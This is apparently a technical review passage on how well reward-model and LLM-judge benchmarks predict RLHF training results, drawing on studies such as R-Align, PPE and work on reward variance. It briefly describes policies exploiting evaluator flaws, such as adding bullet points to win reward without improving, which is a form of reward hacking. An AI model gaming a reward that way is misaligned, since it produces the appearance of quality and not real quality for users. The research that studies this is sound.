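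For best-of-n, Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. Across the reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result on seven tests, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Using a weak generator helped, because stronger models gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model made less difference.

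For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The last column gives its average after training, at the best checkpoint found for each reward model.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the policy, fair to good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
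| Related to the policy, poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Related to the policy, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models in the last row have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy. The highest-scoring one raised the policy's average from 54.1 to 54.5.

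Malik and colleagues don't report the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result, but calculated from their figures it is 0.72 over all 17 reward models. That value depends on the three poor models, which were trained on deliberately reversed preferences. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, while the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is still positive, at 0.65. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

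Among the nine related reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the trained policies differed by only 1.2 points. Taking the best checkpoint may hide some of the variation, because a run that collapses late is still scored at its peak. Other reward-model benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, also agreed well with best-of-n and poorly with PPO.

### Kinship between the reward model and the policy

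Developers usually build a reward model by training a finished language model further to output a score. In the PPO experiments, most of the reward models started from the policy itself or from a later version of it. The three in the last row started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as the policy but was trained differently afterwards. That difference was enough to remove most of the benefit of PPO, and weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not close the gap.

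The training data also mattered, but less. Two reward models started from the policy but were trained only on a preference set whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The policies trained with them performed between the related group and the Llama group.

Malik and colleagues did not establish why it matters whether the reward model and the policy share a base model. They did find that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This preference cannot be the whole explanation, because all the answers in PPO come from the policy, and adding the same bonus to each one doesn't change how they compare. The preference could still do harm indirectly if a reward model built on a different base model rewards the policy for drifting toward another model's style.

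They advise developers to train a reward model from the policy's own starting checkpoint, using the same preference data and settings as a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that model. The Llama group had only three reward models, so the size of the penalty for a mismatch is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to run a short training test before relying on someone else's reward model.

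### Separating the policy's own answers

Accuracy can be enough for best-of-n but too little for training. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that always gets the order right is optimal for it. Policy-gradient training, with methods such as PPO and GRPO, also depends on the distances between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these distances through the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards among a policy's answers to one prompt.

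Take a policy that is equally likely to give any of four answers, with true qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the first small step of plain policy-gradient training, the rise in average quality is proportional to the covariance between reward and quality:

initial gain ∝ ρ × σ(reward) × σ(quality)

This resembles the formula for best-of-n, with the spread of the rewards in place of E(n). Two rewards show the effect:

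| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the four answers | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Covariance with quality | 0.0125 | 0.2 |

B swaps the two middle answers but at first improves the policy 16 times as fast as A does. Multiplying all of A's scores by 20 would fix the problem in this example. But a single multiplier cannot help if a reward model separates other models' answers well but the policy's own answers poorly.

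Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to any reward, including true quality, but it assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, which real training only approximates.

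They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They treated a strong existing reward model's scores as true quality, so they could measure it exactly. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, and added a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

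| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from other models' answers only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, true quality levels off sooner under a learned reward than under the true reward, and can start to fall.

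After one training pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers, the kind of accuracy that benchmarks usually measure. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's inclusion of a perfectly accurate reward designed to make training slow. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy need not correlate negatively in other sets of reward models.

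The third row of the table is more relevant to someone reading a leaderboard. The reward model trained only on other models' answers was as accurate on those answers as any other learned reward model. But it had the lowest accuracy and variance of the five on the answers it would have to score.

### Different policies need different reward models

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy. Suppose a mathematics problem has two excellent solutions, one algebraic and one geometric. One reward model gives a high score only to the algebraic solution, and another only to the geometric one. A policy that sometimes writes the algebraic solution but almost never the geometric one can learn quickly from the first reward model. It learns almost nothing from the second, which gives all its usual answers the same low score. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes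 the geometric solution but almost never the algebraic one. Razin and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no ranking of reward models can hold for every policy.

In practice, too, the best reward model changed with the policy. The experiments used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and policies trained on it gained the most reward. True quality did not rise to match, because the reward model was often wrong. A wide spread of rewards makes a policy learn faster to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake.

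This could partly explain the kinship effect, since a reward model built from the policy may separate the policy's answers better. Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance for their PPO runs, so the connection is a conjecture.

### Ties and GRPO's normalisation

Most of the experiments by Razin and colleagues used a method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt but does not rescale the result. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a small spread in rewards no longer slows training. After this division, the covariance with quality is 1.12 for reward A and 0.89 for reward B, so training is now faster with A, the more accurate reward.

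The division enlarges errors along with the signal. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error makes up about 44% of the variance in A's scores but only 0.2% of the variance in B's. After GRPO brings both to the same scale, nearly half of the variance in A's advantages is still noise. An accurate reward with closely spaced scores works well with GRPO only if those scores are very precise. Razin and colleagues also report that the implications of their theory still hold in experiments with GRPO, so the choice of reward model still depends on the policy even with normalisation.

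Division cannot recover a difference that the evaluator never recorded, as when an LLM judge rounds all four of A's scores to 0.5.

Partial ties lose information too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the example of eight answers to one question, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. Eight answers make 28 pairs. The six equal rewards account for 15 tied pairs, so 54% of the comparisons contain no information about which answer is better. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

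| Reward | Number of answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.56 |

Training makes the six answers tied at 0.8 more probable by the same amount, even if one of them is far better than the rest. Most of the signal pushes the model away from the worst answer. If the worst answer had also scored 0.8, the answer that scored 0.6 would have had an advantage of −2.65 instead of −0.28, even though its own reward would have been the same.

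A single very low reward weakens the comparison among the other answers in its group because it inflates the group's standard deviation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on training reasoning models at Nvidia, describes a penalty that produces such a reward. If an answer to an English prompt mixes in another language, its reward becomes the lowest in the batch minus 10. This strongly discourages mixing languages, but it also makes quality differences among the group's other answers count for less.

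Some ties are correct. For example, "red" and "green" deserve the same reward when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. One part of RewardBench 2 checks that every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model with an arbitrary preference for "red" would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but when all the answers sampled in a group are correct, GRPO would train the policy on that preference at full strength, however small the differences in reward.

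### True/false verdicts and graded scores

Zhang and colleagues measured how ties and accuracy affect real training. They used LLM judges to mark answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. In the standard set-up, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total positive weight. They compared this with a version in which the judge grades each criterion from 0 to 10. With three equally weighted criteria, grading increases the number of possible rewards from four to 31.

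They trained two small policies with GRPO, using either a 3-billion-parameter judge or a 20-billion-parameter one. A larger model then scored the trained policies on four test sets. These are the results with the larger judge:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-1.5B, true/false | Qwen2.5-1.5B, graded | Qwen3-1.7B, true/false | Qwen3-1.7B, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.261 | 0.269 |
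| RaR-Medicine | 0.280 | 0.285 | 0.321 | 0.326 |
| ResearchQA | 0.383 | 0.402 | 0.557 | 0.589 |
| RaR-Science | 0.334 | 0.349 | 0.522 | 0.520 |

With the larger judge, graded scores produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they lowered the judge's accuracy in all four combinations of policy and subject. With the smaller judge, graded scores raised accuracy in three of the four combinations but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

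Ties may explain the larger judge's results. True/false verdicts gave both answers the same reward in 26% to 38% of pairs, depending on the policy, judge and subject. Grading reduced this share in all eight cases. In seven of them, it also reduced the number of groups in which every answer had the same reward.

The evidence is weaker than "seven of eight" sounds, because the average gain was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and several differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each training set-up was also evaluated on two test sets, so the eight comparisons are not independent.

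The fall in accuracy also calls for some caution. The correct labels came from three large language models, not people. For true/false verdicts, Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote and counted each verdict as right or wrong. For grades, they averaged the three models' scores and gave partial credit, so a judge that gave 8 where the reference was 10 lost 0.2. A judge can therefore lose accuracy on grades without making a mistake that true/false scoring would count. One of the three models also graded the trained policies, and it belongs to the same family as the 20-billion-parameter judge. Human raters might have ranked both the judges and the policies differently.

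### Two choices that affected accuracy and training alike

Accuracy and usefulness in training sometimes went together. Many judges write a critique before giving a verdict, on the theory that reasoning first improves the decision. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards was the most accurate arrangement in five of eight cases and produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge, possibly because a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then reaches a verdict that matches it.

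The number of ties does not explain this result. With the smaller judge, putting the verdict before the critique produced more tied rewards than the reverse order in all four combinations of policy and subject, but still gave the better policy in all eight comparisons.

The other choice was whether to mark all the criteria in one call to the judge, which saves money, or each in a separate call. A single call reduced accuracy in seven of eight cases and increased ties in seven of eight. It produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. With a single call, the smaller judge also became more lenient, especially toward criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

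Even so, the trained policies were sometimes only modestly worse. When the smaller judge scored Qwen3-1.7B's science answers in one call, the share of tied pairs rose from 26% to 64%, and a third of the groups provided no signal. The policy's score fell from 0.558 to 0.547 on ResearchQA and from 0.516 to 0.494 on RaR-Science. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods won two comparisons each. A team with a limited budget could reasonably try the single call first and check how many ties it produces.

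### Judges used without training

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve the answers of models that were already trained. They tested the same 20-billion-parameter judge and a 30-billion-parameter one on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. In best-of-n, where the judge picks one of n answers, its choice was better than a single answer in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and n. The average gain rose from 7.8 points out of 100 with four samples to 17.2 with 40.

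The gain was 2.2 times as large with 40 samples as with four. The best-of-n formula predicts a ratio of 2.1 if the within-source correlation stays constant, so the gain shows no sign of the flattening that Tan and colleagues found with translations. However, the test was generous because the judge had the rubric that the final grader would use, and developers seldom have a rubric for a new user's question.

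A round of revision also helped in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The judge picked one to three types of improvement from a fixed list and wrote feedback based on them, and the policy then rewrote its answer. Zhou and colleagues had found little benefit from critiques in JETTS. Some of the difference may come from the rubric, which the judge in the newer study had when it chose the improvements.

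Beam search, in which the judge scores unfinished answers, was less reliable. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 55.1 on science and 52.2 on medicine when it simply wrote one answer:

| Continuations per step, and number kept | Science, 20B judge | Science, 30B judge | Medicine, 20B judge | Medicine, 30B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, keeping 1 | 40.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.0 |
| 8, keeping 2 | 45.4 | 49.1 | 55.6 | 61.9 |
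| 20, keeping 5 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 66.0 |

On science questions, every version of beam search did worse than writing a single answer, even though the same judges had chosen well among complete answers. To score an unfinished answer, a judge has to predict how it will turn out, which is a different task from recognising a good finished one. Keeping only one continuation also makes an early mistake impossible to undo. A judge that does well in best-of-n therefore needs a separate test before a developer uses it to steer generation.

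### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the right verdicts on a benchmark for reasons that no longer lead to right verdicts once training begins. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM judges, the general model Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which was specially trained to compare answers. Their accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and differed by less than a percentage point on two other benchmarks.

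Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Neither the judges' accuracy nor the reward during training predicted the collapse.

The difference lay in the reasons the judges wrote for their verdicts. In one illustration, someone describes freezing during a presentation and receives two replies. The better reply is kind and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A judge that prefers the first reply because of its bullet points gets the right answer, but during training the policy can add bullet points without becoming kinder, and the judge will reward it for doing so.

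To measure this, Lai and colleagues compared each judge's reasons with a reference explanation of why one answer was better. Among correct verdicts, these are the shares whose reasons did not match:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro, another large language model, wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched, though Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a verdict can have more than one valid reason. The reasons a judge writes down also may not be what determined its verdict.

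A comparison of two judges cannot show that bad reasons caused the collapse, since the judges differ in many other ways. Testing the remedy provides better evidence because the judges being compared differ less. Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 as judges, using reinforcement learning on the same data with two different rewards. One rewarded every correct verdict, while the other, called R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only if the reasons also matched the reference. They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, which averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before this training.

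| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

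Rewarding the 14-billion-parameter judge for verdicts alone made it more accurate but worse at giving the right reasons, and the policy trained with it was hardly better than before. At both sizes, R-Align's policy scored about two points higher than the verdict-only one. At the larger size, most of this gain came from three conversational benchmarks, which each rose by 4.0 to 4.5 points. Mathematics and science scores rose less, and coding scores fell slightly. At the smaller size, R-Align's policy was worse than the verdict-only one at following precise instructions.

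Lai and colleagues also propose measuring a judge by the share of comparisons in which it gives both a correct verdict and matching reasons. Across their judges, this share correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' average scores, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but produced a collapsed policy. Among the six Qwen3 judges in the table, the correlations are 0.81 to 0.92 for the new measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy, so accuracy is still informative, though less so than the new measure. With only six judges, these correlations are imprecise. Checking reasons may be most useful for catching a judge like RRM-32B before training starts.

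### Cases where a better evaluator trained a better policy

The experience of Wang and colleagues at Nvidia supports a moderate view of accuracy. They trained reward models of four sizes on the same kind of human preference data, and RewardBench accuracy rose with each increase:

| Parameters | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% |
| 72 billion | 95.2% |

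The larger reward models also produced better policies. The smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style than on its overall quality, much like those of the judge that favored bullet points. Policies trained with the smaller models lost more of their score on Arena-Hard, a conversational benchmark, when the scoring corrected for style. The largest reward model also handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better, which made training more stable.

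Wang and colleagues report that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically trained poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not always train the best. They attribute the mismatch partly to the benchmark and partly to random variation in reinforcement learning, which would make small differences between policies hard to predict with any measure. Malik and colleagues found much the same among related reward models, where the poor ones harmed the policies they trained and the rest trained policies of almost equal quality.

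The Nvidia team also limited what the reward model had to judge. Prompts unlike those in its training data often made the process unstable, so the team used only a subset of the prompts the reward model had been trained on. They left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check answers more reliably. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the policy's result on a mathematics competition by 2%. A reward model's average accuracy matters less if its developers use it only where it is reliable.

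*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence for agreement, though for an easier kind of optimisation. Its method uses a language model to propose criteria for a task, then weights the resulting judges and existing metrics to match human feedback as closely as possible. About 80 rated examples are enough for the method. On five tasks, including travel planning and product descriptions, its scores had Kendall correlations of 0.15 to 0.38 with human ratings, higher than those of the alternatives tested with the same language model.

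Ryan and colleagues tested the method as a training signal by using it to improve an airline customer-service agent. A program can check whether this agent completed its task, so they could compare the learned metric with a fully reliable reward. The agent completed 60% of the test tasks at the start, 68% after they optimised it with the program's checks, and 72% after they optimised it with the learned metric.

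In this experiment, however, the metric had learned from the program's verdicts, not from human ratings, so the result does not show that agreement with people was enough. The optimiser also changed only the agent's instructions, not the model's weights, so it had fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the metric than reinforcement learning would have. The test set had only 25 tasks, so the four-point lead over the reliable reward is a difference of one task.

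## Tests to run on a reward model before training with it

The surest way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and have people rate the results, but few teams have the resources to do that for every candidate. Less demanding tests can shorten the list. Some need only public data and a few hours of scoring, while others require samples from the policy, new human labels or short training runs. Researchers have checked several of these tests against trained policies, usually with fewer than 20 reward models, and the test results were often only weakly related to how well the policies performed.

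### Public preference pairs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The answers come from 20 models, and 6,120 people voted on them.

The researchers calculated several measures from these votes, including ordinary ranking accuracy and measures of system-level agreement with the voters across the 20 models.

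One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately with each of nine reward models to find out which measure predicts training results. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and another answer, drawn at random, became the rejected one. Llama was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Chatbot Arena users compared the trained models blind, casting 12,190 votes.

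The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216. On the usual Elo scale, the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement.

Ranking accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best. The system-level rank correlations were almost unrelated to them, which makes sense because DPO learns from comparisons between single answers. Accuracy on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the scores.

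Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted its policy's score better than its average did. They divided the pairs into categories such as mathematics, coding and hard prompts, and put the category accuracies on a common scale because some categories are harder for every reward model. They then summarised each reward model by a single quantile of its category scores, which could be set anywhere from its worst category to its best. Low quantiles correlated best with the Arena scores, at 0.80. They think this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training.

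### Checkable answers from a single model

The other part of PPE needs no human votes because its questions come from five benchmarks where a program can check the answer. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four models each wrote 32 answers per question. Frick and colleagues dropped most questions where under 10% or over 90% of a model's answers were correct, because these are a poor test of a reward model's ability to choose between answers.

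All 32 answers to a question come from the same model, which removes most stylistic clues. The data can also be used to plot a best-of-n curve up to n = 32. On the coding questions, many reward models' curves rose and then fell as n increased.

Accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer predicted the Arena scores fairly well, as did ROC-AUC. Mathematics was the most predictive subject. The peak and the end of the best-of-n curve were less informative, but Frick and colleagues suggest they may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation than DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers.

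However, a reward model can produce a popular policy and still be poor at identifying correct answers. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program in only 44% of coding pairs, the worst result of the nine reward models, but the policy trained with it came third with voters. A team building a coding assistant should give that 44% far more weight than the Arena score. One advantage of the checkable answers is that they did not become less predictive when the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, whereas the votes became slightly less so.

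### Errors that training tolerates

Ranking accuracy counts all wrongly ordered pairs equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these mistakes don't harm policy-gradient training and that a few speed it up.

Their argument starts from how training changes a policy. In a simple model where answers share no features, each answer has a logit, a number that rises as the answer becomes more likely relative to the others. Each small step changes the logit in proportion to

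push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. The excellent one has a true reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the bad one −1. The policy rarely gives the excellent answer. The table compares training on the true rewards with training on a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push | Reward with the error | Push with the error |
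|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.8 | 0.408 | −1 | −0.024 |
| Bad | 38% | −1 | −0.426 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the average is 0.12, so both better answers have a positive push, but the mediocre answer's is 23 times as large because the policy gives that answer so often. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the excellent answer at first becomes less likely. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer, and learning almost stops because nearly everything the policy writes then earns the same reward. With the error, the average falls to −0.96, only the excellent answer has a positive push, and its probability rises from the start.

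The erroneous reward also has about a tenth of the variance of the true one (0.08 against 0.77). Choosing the reward with the higher variance at the start of training would therefore mean choosing the true one, which gets stuck. Shang and colleagues point out that the stall comes from a later collapse in variance, once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer.

They sort errors into five types:

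| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Harmless, unless the answer is among the best |
| A wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives | Harmless |
| A low score for a common, mediocre answer | Can speed up training |
| A middling score for a common, bad answer | Can stall training |
| A bad answer scored above the best one | Can train the policy to give the bad answer |

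The fourth type is easy to overlook. If the reward model gave the bad answer in the example 0.8 and the mediocre one −1, the excellent answer would still score highest, but the policy could spend a long time giving the bad one.

These results have limits. For rare answers, the proof requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so it covers long runs only if the answers are extremely rare at the start. For mediocre answers, the proven delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough. But the proven ratio between the two training times grows slowly. Making the excellent answer 1,000 times rarer raises it by a factor of only about 1.7, though the real ratio may grow faster. Rewarding one answer also makes similar answers more likely, so if the mediocre answer is a rough version of the excellent one, rewarding it can be the only way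 to reach the excellent one.

The theory also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. Only 15% of groups of eight answers would contain the excellent answer from the example. With the erroneous reward, all answers within each remaining group would get the same reward, so the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both let the model learn both in some runs, but in about half of the runs it learned neither. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

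### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the first type of harmless error into a test. Besides the comparisons that ordinary accuracy counts as correct, harm-aware accuracy accepts those in which every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt:

highest rejected score < the larger of (preferred score, policy's average reward)

One test allows a reward model to score a rejected answer above the preferred one if both scores are below the policy's average reward on that prompt. If the average is 0.4, a reward model that gives the preferred answer 0.1 and the rejected one 0.2 passes, because training will discourage both. Scores of 0.5 and 0.6 fail, because training will encourage the rejected answer more than the preferred one. The developer has to sample some answers from the policy to estimate the average, but can reuse them for every reward model.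 A reward model can also pass while scoring an excellent answer below average, which is harmful if the policy could have learned to give that answer.

To check the measure, they trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models and repeated every run three times. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for true quality. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the gain in true quality, calculated from their published results. It also shows how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the reward model that scores highest on each measure.

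| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped for the two Llama policies, where it picked the best of the 13 reward models. It made no real difference for the other two policies. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, almost no wrongly ordered pair had both answers below the policy's average, so harm-aware and ordinary accuracy were nearly identical. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

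Neither measure predicted the worst failures. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an accuracy of 83%, sixth highest of the 13. It produced the largest gain of all for OLMo-2-1B-SFT and a modest one for the larger Llama, but severely damaged the smaller Llama and the Qwen policy. A reward model that worked for one policy can therefore do serious damage to another.

Shang and colleagues measured these accuracies on the prompts used in training. When they used RewardBench 2 instead, the correlations were much worse and mostly negative.

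### Several ranked answers per prompt

Collecting new human labels costs more, and a developer has to decide how to use them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied this with ten artificial reward models trained on the same preferences, each with a different share of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs.

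For each pair, they optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately with the copy and the true reward, then calculated the share of the possible gain that the copy achieved. For best-of-n, this share equals recovery. For PPO, the policy trained with the true reward sets the upper limit.

Policy regret is the share of the gain that is lost. Accuracy on RewardBench data had a rank correlation with policy regret of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward model copies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results. A later comparison, apparently under the same PPO settings, found a correlation of 0.48, so the 0.61 figure is uncertain.

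Some of this scatter is hard to avoid. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Wen and colleagues solved this case numerically, but it also has an exact solution. When optimisation raises the reward model's score, the part of the rise that is real is

real part = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 65% gives 21%, 75% gives 50% and 90% gives 90%. The reward models in the experiment did not all follow this curve. For one choice of true reward, quality hardly fell as best-of-n drew more samples, while for another it fell with nearly every copy, and accuracy alone did not distinguish the two cases.

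Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two improved the prediction, but only slightly:

| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Kendall's correlation within each prompt | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gain from best-of-5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Calibration error measures how far the confidence implied by the gap between two scores is from how often the reward model is right. In this experiment, it barely helped predict which reward model would work, though Gehrmann may be right to warn that benchmarks like RewardBench 2 can miss calibration problems because they report only accuracy.

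When the total number of answers was fixed, collecting more answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. When the number of human comparisons was fixed, having more answers per prompt helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but had no significant advantage for PPO.

The quality of the answers people compared made a larger difference. The most predictive pairs contained a middling and a poor answer for best-of-n, but a very good and a middling answer for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to judge better answers as training proceeds. The result fits Shang and colleagues' theory that the policy's progress depends on the reward model not mistaking common, middling answers for excellent ones.

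Surprisingly, using the policy's own answers did not consistently help. Of the four models that supplied answers, the policy gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n (0.64) and the highest for PPO (0.65), but the differences were too small to mean much. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' argument that a reward model should be tested on the training prompts and the policy's own answers. But the artificial reward models differed only in how many labels were reversed, which probably harms their judgement of every model's answers equally. Real reward models also differ in base model and training data, and can judge one model's answers well and another's poorly. The experiment does support testing on the training prompts, because accuracy predicted the PPO results less well as Wen and colleagues rewrote more of the prompts.

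### Best-of-n as a rehearsal for training

A developer can also test the reward model with the actual policy, without training the policy, by using the reward model to choose the best of n sampled answers and having people or an independent judge grade the chosen ones. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides data on this, although it mainly introduces a new benchmark.

The benchmark tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, a language model wrote one answer to satisfy the user's criteria and the other to avoid them. Human annotators gave both kinds of answer average scores above 4 out of 5 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but the answers written to avoid the user's criteria scored only about 1.5 on those criteria. No reward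 model exceeded 76% accuracy in any subject.

Ma and colleagues tested the benchmark's predictions by using six reward models with a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters, both for best-of-16 sampling and as the reward in PPO. An LLM judge given the user's criteria graded the results.

| Reward model | Rank by accuracy | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
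| Skywork-V2 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

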